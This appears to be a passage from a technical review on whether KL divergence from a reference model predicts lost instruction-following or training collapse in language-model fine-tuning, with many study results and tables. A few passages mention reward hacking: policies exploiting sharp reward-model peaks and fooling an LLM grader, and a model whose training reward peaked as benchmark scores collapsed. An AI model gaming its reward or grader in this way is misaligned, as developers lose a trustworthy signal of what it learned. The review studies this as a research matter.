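The average change shrank steadily as β grew, although some individual measures moved back and forth. The penalty shrank some improvements as well as the declines. This is good evidence that limiting divergence limits changes in behaviour on average, at least in supervised training.

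Even with the strongest penalty, there was more change than with GRPO at a coefficient (β) of 0.005. This comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of models and scores, and a given β is not equivalent in the two objectives. But it fits the view of Chen and colleagues that reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour mainly because it trains on the model's own responses.

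Elcock and colleagues then looked for matching changes inside the networks. For each of seven traits, such as refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking, they assembled pairs of examples that differ in that trait. They recorded the model's activations on both groups of examples and measured the distance between the average activations for the two groups. If the distance falls to 0.87 times its value before training, the model separates the two kinds of example less sharply.

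Supervised fine-tuning shortened several of these distances, while GRPO left them mostly unchanged. Across trained checkpoints, the change in distance correlated with the change in behaviour for all seven traits, with absolute correlations ranging from 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems to 0.95 for power-seeking. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and power-seeking. A team would therefore have to work out for each trait whether a shorter distance meant better or worse behaviour before using the distance as a warning.

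The seven traits did not include instruction-following. The correlations also seem to combine checkpoints from different training methods, so they may have the same weakness as the pooled KL correlations in the previous section.

In the supervised runs, the internal representations moved further from those of the original model at every checkpoint, even when a behaviour such as sycophancy was returning toward its original level. This matters for any measure of distance, including KL, because a model can regain its old behaviour without returning to its old internal state.

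### IFEval and KL after each of four stages

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, measured IFEval and KL several times during reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on four tasks in turn: Countdown puzzles, mathematics, chemistry questions, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each stage used 200 training prompts.

One paper compared GRPO without a KL penalty to evolution strategies, a method that doesn't compute gradients. At each step, this method makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and scores them on the task. It then shifts the original weights towards the noise that produced good scores.

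After every stage, Hoy and colleagues measured strict accuracy on IFEval and reverse KL from the original model on held-out prompts for each of the four tasks. The KL columns below show the average over the four tasks, in nats.

| Last stage completed | GRPO, IFEval | GRPO, KL | Evolution strategies, IFEval | Evolution strategies, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 0 | 79.7 | 0 |
| Countdown | 80.6 | 0.13 | 80.0 | 0.13 |
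| Mathematics | 80.6 | 0.16 | 82.6 | 0.43 |
| Chemistry | 81.7 | 0.93 | 82.3 | 0.97 |
| BoolQ | 78.4 | 0.50 | 81.9 | 0.85 |

Under GRPO, the IFEval score was highest when the average KL was highest. The score then fell by 3.3 points during the BoolQ stage, while the average KL dropped by almost half. A team relying on average KL would have suspected a loss of instruction-following one stage too early and become less concerned when the score actually fell.

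That reading rests on uncertain numbers. The 3.3-point fall is about 1.4 standard errors for two independent scores on 541 prompts. The KL of 0.93 is the average of three runs with different random seeds, and one run accounts for most of it. In that run, training during the chemistry stage added 3.74 nats of KL on chemistry prompts, while the median across the three runs was 0.12.

The medians don't support a simple link with IFEval either. The median KL added on the other three tasks was nearly the same in both stages, at 0.01 to 0.05 nats during Countdown and 0.01 to 0.06 nats during BoolQ, but the IFEval score rose by 0.9 points during Countdown and fell by 3.3 points during BoolQ.

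Evolution strategies changed the model more broadly than GRPO did. The KL on tasks outside the current stage averaged 53% of the KL on the task in training, compared with 23% for GRPO, although this varied a lot between seeds. The weights also moved about 90 times as far. With evolution strategies, the IFEval score rose by 2.2 points, while accuracy on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%. With GRPO, IFEval fell by 1.3 points and MMLU rose by 0.8. The broader drift therefore came with a loss of knowledge but not of instruction-following, which could not be inferred from the KL values.

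Hoy and colleagues also moved the original weights in a straight line towards the GRPO solution and past it. Accuracy on the training task rose quickly, but soon fell once the weights had passed the trained model. Moving in this direction also lowered IFEval and MMLU scores more than moving the same distance in a random direction. This suggests that a GRPO model may have little room to go further in the same direction. But training doesn't follow a straight line, and it samples new responses as it goes, so a real run might change direction before any damage occurred.

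None of these studies plots IFEval against KL across the checkpoints of a single reinforcement-learning run. Hoy and colleagues come closest, with four measurements after training began, each following a change of task. Elcock and colleagues have checkpoints within a run but no KL measurements, and Gao and colleagues have a detailed KL curve but no direct measure of instruction-following. These studies therefore don't show the shape of the curve that a team would want for setting a KL limit.

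### Divergence on a fixed reference set

KL can jump from one checkpoint to the next without a matching jump in performance. In *Continual Learning for Sequential Personalization of Small Language Models*, Paula, Kupssinskü and Barros (2026) trained three models of about a billion parameters on three tasks in turn: classifying central bank statements, answering school science questions, and solving arithmetic problems. They used supervised fine-tuning with LoRA, not reinforcement learning, and measured KL on a fixed set of held-out prompts. The table gives KL from the original model, in nats, averaged over three seeds.

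| Model | After banking | After science | After arithmetic | Change in average accuracy during arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.02 | 3.68 | 8.02 | −11.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 0.47 | 0.37 | 3.27 | −1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.49 | 0.66 | 3.80 | −9.3 |

The arithmetic stage raised KL by about 3 nats in both Qwen and Llama, but Llama lost nearly five times as much accuracy across the three tasks. When Paula and colleagues reversed the order and began with arithmetic, that stage again produced the largest increase in KL in every model, so the size of the increase depended heavily on the task.

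Some of it may come from how they measured KL. They compared only the models' predictions for the first token after each prompt. The banking and science tasks trained the models to reply with a single letter, and the arithmetic task trained them to reply with a bare number. A change in how responses begin affects a first-token measure especially strongly, whether or not it affects anything else.

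Across the 18 checkpoints from both orders, KL correlated at −0.68 with average accuracy, so checkpoints further from the base model tended to do worse. The correlation was −0.85 in the original order but only −0.29 in the reversed one. Paula and colleagues therefore describe KL as a useful monitoring signal, but not as a universal predictor or as a basis for fixed thresholds yet.

### How a sudden change can look gradual

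A jump between two measurements may have taken anywhere from one update to the whole interval between them. Each stage in the study by Paula and colleagues lasted only about 31 updates, so the rise during arithmetic was fast. Most studies leave much wider gaps. Suppose a model's IFEval score falls from 80 to 50 between steps 610 and 630, but the team tests it only at steps 500 and 750. A line through the two results would show a mild decline of 0.12 points per step over 250 steps, although the score actually fell by 1.5 points per step over 20 steps.

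The uncontrolled runs of Umer and colleagues got worse three epochs in a row. This is better evidence of gradual change than a single decline would be, because one sudden drop followed by a plateau would not produce three declines. But each epoch could still contain its own sudden drop.

Averaging over kinds of instruction has a similar effect. Suppose IFEval's 25 types have equal weight and a model passes each type 80% of the time. If the model loses the ability to follow one type every 40 steps, the overall score falls by 3.2 points each time and reaches zero after 1,000 steps. With a test every 100 steps, the plot would look like a steady slope, even though the model lost each ability suddenly.

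An average over unrelated benchmarks can almost entirely hide a collapse on one of them. If one of the four models in the study by Elcock and colleagues had lost 30 points on IFEval and nothing else had changed, the average over all 60 results would have fallen by half a point.

Averaging over seeds also obscures the timing of changes. If ten runs collapse at ten different steps, their mean declines in small stages, unlike any of the individual runs. Hoy and colleagues' chemistry stage shows this on a small scale. The average KL rose moderately, but it rose sharply in one run and barely changed in the other two.

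A pass-or-fail check can also cause the opposite error by making a gradual change look sudden. Suppose a model's responses grow by a few words at every checkpoint. For a prompt with the limit "less than 487 words", a response passes at 486 words and fails at 487. If many test prompts had the same limit, the score would drop all at once. IFEval's varied limits make the drop more gradual, but a team that writes its own small test set could easily have this problem.

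A team can find out which kind of change it has without testing every checkpoint. KL is available at nearly every step, so the team can look first where it rises abruptly. If there is no such rise, the team can take checkpoints saved every 10 steps and test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contains the drop, and so on. In a run of 1,000 steps, this locates a single large drop to within 10 steps after about seven IFEval tests.

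## What happens when the divergence penalty is strengthened or removed

KL divergence could predict lost instruction-following without causing it. For example, longer responses might both raise the divergence and break more word limits. A penalty that restored the base model's vocabulary but didn't change response length would then lower the divergence without helping the model follow word limits. To find out whether divergence itself causes the loss, researchers have to change it and measure whether instruction-following changes too.

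The obvious way to test the penalty's effect is to vary its coefficient, β, but a larger β also slows learning. A model that has barely changed has forgotten little, so a better score on old tasks counts as preservation only if the model has also learned the new task.

### From pretraining data to no penalty at all

OpenAI ran an early test of a stronger KL penalty for the InstructGPT paper. Reinforcement learning made people prefer the model's responses, but it lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. Raising the KL coefficient to as much as 2.0, a hundred times its default, cut the reward substantially but did not fully restore either score. Using GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. Mixing pretraining updates into the run worked better, greatly reducing the drops in benchmark scores while human raters liked the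 responses as much as before.

The ability at risk in that experiment was reading comprehension, while instruction-following improved. The result still suggests that it matters which text a constraint acts on, since the penalty acted on users' prompts and the pretraining updates used the broad mix of text from which the model had learned to read.

Developers of later reasoning models had other reasons to doubt the KL penalty. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it slows training and may not improve results, and that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open models, abandoned it for tasks with rule-based rewards. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty affected true quality much as stopping the run earlier did. DAPO and GSPO, two 2025 variants of GRPO,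 removed the KL term so that models could learn more, according to Luo and colleagues. DAPO's designers argued that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes what can happen if the penalty stays. After a few hundred steps, the divergence from a fixed reference dominates the objective and drowns out the useful part of the gradient. In GRPO, the weight on each sampled token is its advantage plus

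$$\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}-1\right)$$

where the fraction is the reference model's probability for that token divided by the policy's. Take β = 0.04. If training has raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.5, this term is −0.032, which is tiny next to an advantage of around 1. But if training has lowered a token's probability from 0.5 to 0.01, the term is +1.96 whenever the policy does sample that token, so it can outweigh the advantage.

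The penalty also gains influence as the model improves, because it is the only training signal left when every response in a group is correct. At a pass rate of 95%, that happens in about two-thirds of groups of eight.

### A penalty on the new task's prompts

Luo and colleagues tested the penalty on models that take images as well as text. They suspected that earlier studies had found little forgetting because the models already knew the benchmarks, so they built a new one, MRCL, from five datasets released in 2025. These cover medical images, shortest paths through a grid, geometry, jigsaw puzzles and financial charts. They trained Qwen3-VL models on the five tasks in that order, for 300 to 600 steps each, and retested the earlier tasks after every stage. They compared GRPO without a KL penalty to GRPO with β = 0.04. The table shows average accuracy in percent and the drop in percentage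 points.

| Model | KL penalty | Just after training on each task | At the end | Average drop on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | None | 55.9 | 44.3 | 14.5 |
| 2 billion parameters | β = 0.04 | 48.8 | 42.3 | 8.1 |
| 4 billion parameters | None | 59.3 | 48.5 | 13.6 |
| 4 billion parameters | β = 0.04 | 58.7 | 52.2 | 8.2 |

Models trained with GRPO clearly forget here, unlike in most of the language experiments. Luo and colleagues conclude that the penalty fails to reduce this forgetting and makes the models learn less, though their results are somewhat more favorable to it. With the penalty, the drop in scores on earlier tasks was about 40% smaller in both models. The smaller model had also learned less, so it had less to forget, but the larger one learned almost as much as it did without the penalty.

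The grid task accounts for nearly all of the difference in final scores between runs with and without the penalty. When that task is excluded, the two final averages are within a point of each other for both models. On the grid task, the penalty had opposite effects on the two models. The larger model learned more with it (53.9% against 46.1%) and kept more (32.7% against 15.3%). The smaller model learned half as much (25.9% against 54.8%) and ended at 4.4% instead of 17.1%. Some of this may be chance, since there was apparently only one run per setting and no penalised run of the 8-billion-parameter model.

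Luo and colleagues blame the fact that GRPO computes the penalty on the current task's prompts rather than the old task's, a mismatch shown by their bound. This explanation is plausible, but the paper does not report how far the penalised models moved on the old tasks, which would have tested it directly.

### Protecting the old tasks through the weights

Luo and colleagues' own method, Continual Policy Optimization (CPO), tries to limit divergence on old tasks without storing any old prompts. For a small change in the weights, and ignoring interactions between them, that divergence is approximately

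$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{old}}\approx\tfrac12\sum_k F_k\,(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2$$

Here θ̃<sub>k</sub> is the value of weight *k* after training on the old task, and θ<sub>k</sub> is its current value. *F*<sub>k</sub>, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the old task's output probabilities are to that weight. Calculating it would require the old prompts. CPO assumes instead that a task is most sensitive to the weights that moved most during training on it. After each task, it marks the top 2.5% of weights in each block of the network (10% in the smallest model). During later tasks, it penalises any further movement of the marked weights in proportion to its size.

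CPO builds on GSPO, which has no KL penalty. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the two learned new tasks about equally well, averaging 69.7% and 70.1% just after training. By the end, CPO averaged 67.3% and GSPO 55.9%. CPO's advantage over the next best reinforcement-learning method was similar in the largest model, at 10.9 points, and smaller in the smallest, at 3.9. Choosing the protected weights at random gave a final average of only 56.2%. Penalizing the square of the weights' movement gave only 57.4%, because it let many protected weights drift slightly.

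On eleven image benchmarks outside the five tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.5% before training, 64.3% after CPO and 50.9% after GSPO. Divergence on prompts from earlier tasks was also much lower after CPO than after GSPO.

A reinforcement-learning run can protect old abilities with almost no loss of learning. It is less clear whether the lower divergence protected them, because CPO constrains the weights, and that constraint could explain both the lower divergence and the retained scores. None of the benchmarks measures instruction-following.

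### When the reward does the damage

A divergence penalty sometimes limits harm only because it limits training. In *Where to Look*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to move through simulated homes until its view matched a target image. Supervised fine-tuning on expert routes, with a short written reason for each move, brought its success rate to 24.8% on 500 test tasks. They then applied GRPO to individual decisions, giving a full reward for the expert's next move and a small reward for any reply in the right format.

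| Training | Success | Stops in the wrong place |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 24.8% | 2.4% |
| GRPO, β = 0.05 | 15.0% | 10.9% |
| GRPO, β = 0.01 | 9.4% | 23.5% |

The looser penalty did more damage, but even the tighter one left the model well below its starting point. The model trained with β = 0.01 seemed to do well on single decisions, choosing the expert's move 72% of the time and using the required format in 99.98% of its replies. But a route takes many decisions, and at that rate the chance of getting eight in a row right is about 7%. Li, Zhu and colleagues also point out that the model had practised only on positions along the expert's route, so it never learned to recover from a mistake.

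Rewarding whole routes gave a different result. Starting from a stronger supervised model with a success rate of 50.8%, GRPO with the same β of 0.01 reached 51.4%. The learning rate was ten times lower, so the comparison isn't exact, but β alone doesn't determine the outcome. With the single-decision reward, the best penalty would have been one strong enough to prevent the model from changing at all.

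The model still followed the format, which was part of the reward, after losing more than half of its success rate. A test of instruction-following that checked only format would have missed this decline.

### Penalties in supervised training

Supervised fine-tuning usually moves a model further from its base model, so a penalty has more change to limit. In Elcock and colleagues' sweep over β, behaviour changed less as the penalty grew. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much such a penalty reduces performance on the new task. They trained Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions paired only with final answers, then tested it on chemistry and on five unrelated benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and programming.

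| Training | Chemistry | Unrelated benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 42.2 |
| All weights, no penalty | 59.7 | 33.6 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.05 | 39.4 | 30.0 |
| KL penalty, weight 0.5 | 22.4 | 36.1 |
| Selected layers only, no penalty | 29.6 | 44.0 |

Making the penalty ten times stronger recovered half of the 12 points lost on the unrelated benchmarks but removed 17 of the 20 points gained in chemistry. The trade-off was better when the model was trained to translate to and from low-resource languages, where the stronger penalty raised the score on the unrelated benchmarks from 8.7 to 33.0.

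Training only the bottom 4 and top 16 layers beat the stronger penalty in both columns of the table. It also produced a smaller KL divergence than full fine-tuning or LoRA, the other two unpenalised methods that Tu and colleagues compared. A model can evidently stay close to its starting point and still learn a fair amount of chemistry, but using the explicit penalty to keep it close sacrificed a lot of performance. The weak penalty did worse than no penalty in both columns, although the penalised runs used a separate fine-tuning recipe that may differ in other ways.

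Tu and colleagues counted how often a response contained exactly one properly marked block of reasoning, but they did not run IFEval. The original model met this standard in 87.9% of responses, compared with 92.5% after training selected layers, 41.4% after LoRA and 8.9% after full fine-tuning. Divergence increased across the three training methods in the same order. Keeping to a layout is a simple form of instruction-following, so this result fits the idea that greater divergence goes with worse instruction-following. However, it compares only three methods and has all the weaknesses of the earlier comparisons.

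### A penalty on ordinary conversations

If the penalty acts on the wrong prompts, a team can compute it on different ones. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried this in a preliminary experiment in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, while fine-tuning Qwen3-8B to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit to a prompt would have changed its response. In 1% of the training samples, they added a KL penalty towards the original model on general chat data from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and a chatbot.

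On held-out conversations, the trained model's divergence from the original was 0.03 (presumably in nats per token), about as much as compressing a model's weights to 4 bits causes. The model also kept its ability to reason before answering, which the same training normally damages. Karvonen and colleagues had hoped the penalty might make the model's predictions more accurate. It did not, but they report no loss of accuracy either.

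At 0.03 nats per token, a 500-token response accumulates 15 nats of KL divergence, far beyond the 2 nats at which the theoretical bound becomes uninformative. The preserved behaviour is therefore an experimental finding that could not have been derived from the bound.

The task also made it unusually easy to preserve the model's ordinary responses, because the model only had to learn one-word answers to a peculiar kind of question. A GRPO run on mathematics changes how the model writes long responses in general, so a penalty on conversations would probably interfere more with learning the task. For instruction-following, the natural choice would be to apply the penalty to prompts with explicit constraints, such as word limits. None of these experiments used such a penalty.

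### Distilling from the earlier checkpoint

On-policy distillation trains a student on its own responses, and its only objective is to minimize reverse KL from a teacher. If the teacher is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, this objective is a KL penalty without a reward term.

Thinking Machines' October 2025 post *On-Policy Distillation* describes using the method to restore lost instruction-following. The company trained Qwen3-8B on internal documents so that the model could answer questions about them, but this made it worse at following instructions. The company then distilled from the original Qwen3-8B into the trained model, using general chat prompts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

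| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18 | 85 |
| Trained on documents only | 43 | 45 |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36 | 79 |
| The same mixture, then distillation | 41 | 83 |

Distillation brought the IFEval score nearly back to its original level, and the model kept its new knowledge. This is the closest thing to a direct test of the causal claim, since the company lowered the divergence on chat prompts and instruction-following rose. But the 4-point rise is only about 1.6 standard errors if the two scores on 541 prompts are treated as independent. As with InstructGPT, most of the protection came from training on the right kind of text, since mixing chat data into the earlier training made a difference of 34 points.

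The original damage came from supervised training, so it is unclear how well on-policy distillation would repair a loss from reinforcement learning. It would at least be easy to try. Maginative's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* points out that the method needs a capable teacher, and a team that has saved its starting checkpoint already has one.

Thinking Machines also found that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on its own responses lowered its IFEval score. A low divergence at the start of a run therefore does not protect a model if nothing keeps pulling it back. Such data would leave the model unchanged on average, but each batch is a finite sample, so each update moves the model slightly, and the fixed responses then match its current behaviour less and less. In distillation, the student keeps generating new responses while the teacher stays fixed, so training can correct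 these small errors.

### Letting the reference move

Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes one such method, Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and resets the optimizer's running averages of past gradients. Just after a reset, the ratio in GRPO's penalty term is 1, so the penalty has no effect until the policy changes again.

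*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reset both the reference model and the optimizer when long runs stalled or got worse. In one run, continuing with the same settings led to a sharp drop in validation scores on Codeforces, a competitive programming benchmark. In other cases, progress levelled off and the KL divergence suddenly rose. The resets restored stability and allowed further progress.

Each reset changed two things, so the researchers could not tell which one helped. Old gradient averages alone might have caused the instability. A reset only removes the pull toward the original model and cannot bring the model closer to it, so the recovery on programming did not depend on returning to the original model.

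The gap between total divergence and the sum of the dashboard's peaks can widen with every reset. For two normal distributions with standard deviation 1, the KL divergence is half the squared distance between their means. Ten rounds of 0.1 nats each, all in the same direction, therefore produce a divergence of 10 nats from the original distribution, while the ten peaks add up to only 1 nat.

Ackermann and colleagues offer a reason why such a large divergence need not do harm when the reward comes from a learned model. They argue that policies tend to exploit sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to a response greatly raises its score without making it much better. For a simplified policy with continuous outputs, they prove that flatter optima contain fewer such peaks. In their text summarisation experiments, resets led the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model was also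 more accurate.

They then dropped the KL penalty and penalised sharpness directly, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

where *J* is the expected reward and γ sets how strongly the objective discourages large gradients. Nothing in this objective ties the policy to its starting point. It still gave better results than a KL penalty across their experiments. With a rule-based mathematics reward, for instance, it kept the model from concentrating too much on format, and when another language model graded the answers, it prevented the policy from fooling the grader.

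This weakens the original case for the penalty, which was to keep the policy where its reward was reliable. But it is weak evidence about instruction-following that the reward does not cover, since a policy at a flat optimum of a mathematics reward could still ignore every word limit.

### Preservation or slower learning

Penalizing divergence on the training task's own prompts had mixed results. It reduced forgetting in Luo and colleagues' larger model with little loss of learning on the new task, but in their smaller model and in the chemistry runs, much of the reduction came from learning less. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty from GRPO, most runs barely changed because the models had forgotten little to begin with. Constraints aimed at old behaviour did better. CPO, the penalty on conversations and distillation on chat prompts all preserved or restored abilities without a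 clear loss on the new task, although only the distillation experiment included IFEval.

To tell whether the penalty preserves instruction-following or only slows learning, a team would have to compare runs at the same score on the new task. It could train one instruction-tuned model with several values of β, save frequent checkpoints, and run IFEval on those that solve, say, 60% of the mathematics problems. If the runs with a larger β score higher on IFEval at that point, the penalty is helping to preserve instruction-following. If they all score the same, stopping training earlier would have worked just as well. None of these studies made that comparison for GRPO.

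Strengthening the penalty also makes the logged KL a less informative measure of instruction-following, because training is then pushed harder to lower that same KL, and on prompts that may contain no instructions to break. A run with a larger β will usually show a lower KL whether or not the model still does as users ask. The KL is more informative if the team measures it on held-out prompts to which the penalty does not apply.

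## Sudden collapse, and what the divergence curve showed first

Some runs fail within a few steps, and KL divergence has been a poor early warning of these failures. In the few published cases where researchers logged divergence from the reference model, it seems to have jumped as the model broke or just afterwards. Several well-documented collapses were published without a divergence curve.

### A bad update at step 20

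Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to search for information and write long answers. A judge model checked each response against a list of criteria for that question, and the reward was the share of criteria met. The model being trained also wrote the criteria. Training ran in stages, each starting from the previous stage's checkpoint and using GRPO with four responses per prompt and β = 0.001. Mei and colleagues recommend stopping after two or three stages, but they trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for five to see how it would fail.

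| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL at the end | 0.310 | 0.094 | 0.086 | 0.066 | 0.055 |
| Highest KL | 0.310 | 0.094 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.742 |
| Lowest entropy | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Average reward in training | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Responses with extreme scores | 9.6% | 5.4% | 19.5% | 24.9% | 76.7% |
| Average on three research benchmarks | 50.8 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 22.7 | Unusable |

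In the fifth stage, a single update at step 20 caused the collapse. KL at that step was 0.105 nats per token, no higher than the peak of the healthy third stage, and it later reached 0.742. Training software usually computes KL on responses that the model wrote before the update, which would explain the delay.

After step 20, the part of the loss that depends on reward was exactly zero, and the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) fell from about 0.15 to 0.003. KL drifted down to 0.055, the lowest final value of any stage, but the model stayed broken, so the low KL was not a sign of recovery.

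1. All four responses to a prompt now earned the same score, so every advantage was zero and the reward had no effect on training.
2. The KL penalty still had a gradient, though a tiny one at β = 0.001. With nothing to oppose it, the penalty pulled the policy back towards the reference model.
3. KL therefore fell whether or not the model was regaining any ability.
4. The reference was the checkpoint from stage four, which had already lost more than half its benchmark score. Even a KL of zero would only have brought back that damaged model.

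A KL divergence of 0.055 nats per token is not small, because it adds up to 27.5 nats over a 500-token response. A policy with that divergence could always write the same response, one that the reference model would produce about once in 900 billion attempts.

KL was already misleading before stage five because the reference model changed at every stage. In stage four, the benchmark average fell from 51.1 to 22.7 while the training reward rose to its highest level. Yet the final KL was lower than in any earlier stage because it measured only the distance from the stage-three checkpoint, so a team relying on low KL would have continued training.

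Mei and colleagues attribute the zero advantages to the four responses having become nearly identical. That is hard to reconcile with the final entropy of 1.27, about the same as at the end of the healthy third stage. Entropy measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are, so a model that keeps writing the same response should have an entropy near zero. The advantages would also be zero, and the gradient would vanish, if the four responses were different nonsense and the judge rated them all zero. Mei and colleagues did find random tokens and stray Korean text in this model's over-trained outputs.

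They recommend stopping training when the share of responses that score 0 or at least 0.99 exceeds both 15% and twice the previous stage's share. This rule would have ended the run at stage three, one stage before the benchmark scores fell. They report that the rule also worked on a 14-billion-parameter model, but the share there rose only 2.4-fold, from 2.6% to about 6%, so the rule as written would not have stopped that run.

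### A collapse after 750 steps

In *RLoop*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a slower failure. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained model, on 17,000 mathematics problems with DAPO, which has no KL penalty. The gradient norm stayed manageable for about 600 steps, then climbed past 50. The run collapsed around step 750.

The published curves cover gradient norm, entropy and accuracy but not KL, so we cannot tell from this run whether KL would have risen first. The gradient norm gave roughly 150 steps of warning. Validation accuracy, measured on the 2024 AIME competition, gave more. It peaked at around step 300 and then declined steadily for some 450 steps before the model failed, even though the training reward was still rising for most of that time. Entropy generally rose during the run, so an alarm for low entropy would not have triggered.

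To prevent the collapse, Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained in rounds of 200 steps. After each round, they took the policy from the start of that round, fine-tuned it on correct solutions to hard problems, and began the next round from the result. The gradient norm stayed below 0.3, which they attribute to repeatedly returning to a stable starting point. But the ordinary run was also stable for its first 600 steps, so the short rounds may have ended before instability could develop.

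### One practitioner's failed runs

The fastest collapse Verma reports came from training Qwen3-14B to fix bugs in real software repositories. Each of the roughly 280 tasks gave a reward of 1 if the repository's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The run used plain GRPO on all the weights, with no KL penalty. Within 30 steps, entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 and responses shrank to about four tokens. Verma lists a KL spike as a sign secondary to entropy, but doesn't give its size or timing.

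The next version, which added a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and Clip-Cov, did not collapse. Clip-Cov limits updates on the tokens that reduce entropy most. Because both changes were made at once, it is unclear whether the penalty helped. The fifth version collapsed at steps 18 to 22, apparently with the penalty still in place, and Verma blames a learning rate that stayed constant while entropy fell. The sixth version used a lower, decaying learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov and a stronger KL penalty (β = 0.01). It stayed stable to step 146 but learned almost nothing, and only about 5% of its attempts passed any test.

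Verma found a different loss after updating all the weights of Qwen3-14B in mathematics training. The model's accuracy on AIME problems with reasoning switched on fell from 45.8% to 22.2%. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA instead scored 46.7%. Verma repeated each evaluation three or four times, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the fall. But the figures come from single checkpoints with no accompanying KL values, so they cannot show whether the loss was sudden or whether the divergence tracked it.

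Verma also argues that the direction in which a model's internal activations move matters more than how far they move. The evidence comes mainly from two runs on a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Freezing the router moved the activations "inward" relative to the original model, and validation accuracy reached 55.5%. Adding noise to the router moved them "outward", and accuracy reached 65.0%.

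If this were right, it would be a serious problem for using KL to measure damage, because KL doesn't measure the direction of movement. But the second run's activations turned inward at step 125 while its accuracy stayed high. Verma interprets that turn as consolidation, and so treats inward movement as a bad sign in one run and a good sign in the other. Verma acknowledges that the link is only a correlation and that no experiment has reversed the direction while holding everything else fixed.

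Reports like this can show that a failure happened and roughly what the dashboard looked like. They are much weaker evidence about causes or how common a failure is, because most settings had a single run and some versions changed several things together. Some details also conflict. Verma's catalogue of failures lists the fifth software run as a collapse after about 80 stable steps, but the account of the run puts the collapse at steps 18 to 22. Verma advises scepticism about gains of around two percentage points from a single seed. The software collapse was far larger, but the comparison between the two routers needs more runs.

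### What makes a run collapse

One cause of sudden collapse is a single update that is too large. GRPO's clip does not limit the size of a step. At the first update on a fresh batch, every probability ratio is 1, so the clip has no effect and a large gradient can move the policy far outside the clip's range in one step. KL measured before that step will not reveal the risk if the model was still close to its reference.

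A wrong setting can have the same effect. According to Verma, using GRPO's clip range of 0.2 with GSPO makes the loss invalid on the first step, with a gradient norm of around a million. GSPO applies one ratio to the whole response and normally needs a range of about 0.0003 to 0.0004.

Another cause is loss of variety. As the model samples fewer alternatives, more groups receive equal scores and provide no signal to correct the policy. Reverse KL can miss much of this change because of how it relates to entropy:

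$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

The last term is the policy's entropy. The term before it, the cross-entropy, is the average negative log-probability per token that the reference model assigns to the policy's text. Suppose both start at 0.42 nats per token, so that KL is zero, and entropy then falls to 0.03. For this same loss of variety, KL is only 0.12 if the policy has settled on text that is also likely under the reference, with a cross-entropy of 0.15, but 2.97 if the text is very unlikely under the reference, with a cross-entropy of 3.

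The cause that researchers have isolated most cleanly is a mismatch between the separate programs that large training systems use to sample responses and compute gradients. Rounding differences make the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even when their weights are identical. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates two ratios for each token. The update ratio compares the trainer's current probability with its probability when the response was sampled. The mismatch ratio compares that earlier probability with the sampler's. GRPO clips only the update ratio. Neither ratio involves the reference model, so a curve of divergence from that model cannot isolate the mismatch.

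*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) tested the effect by building a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. The first comparison trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a simple policy-gradient method. With the ordinary sampler, validation reward on AIME problems reached 0.293, then fell to 0.067 after step 280. With the matched sampler, it rose to 0.534. Everything else was the same, so the mismatch alone was enough to cause the collapse.

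A single token may be enough to start a collapse. *LongCat-Next*, a 2026 report on a model that handles several kinds of media, describes tokens with a probability above 0.4 in the sampler but only about 0.01 in the trainer. The typical difference for other tokens in the same response was about 0.001. The log-ratio for such a mismatched token is about 3.7 nats, but it adds less than 0.001 nats per token when averaged over a 4,000-token response, so the average can look normal. Filtering out the affected samples kept the noisy data out of training, while other attempted fixes only delayed the failure by a few steps.

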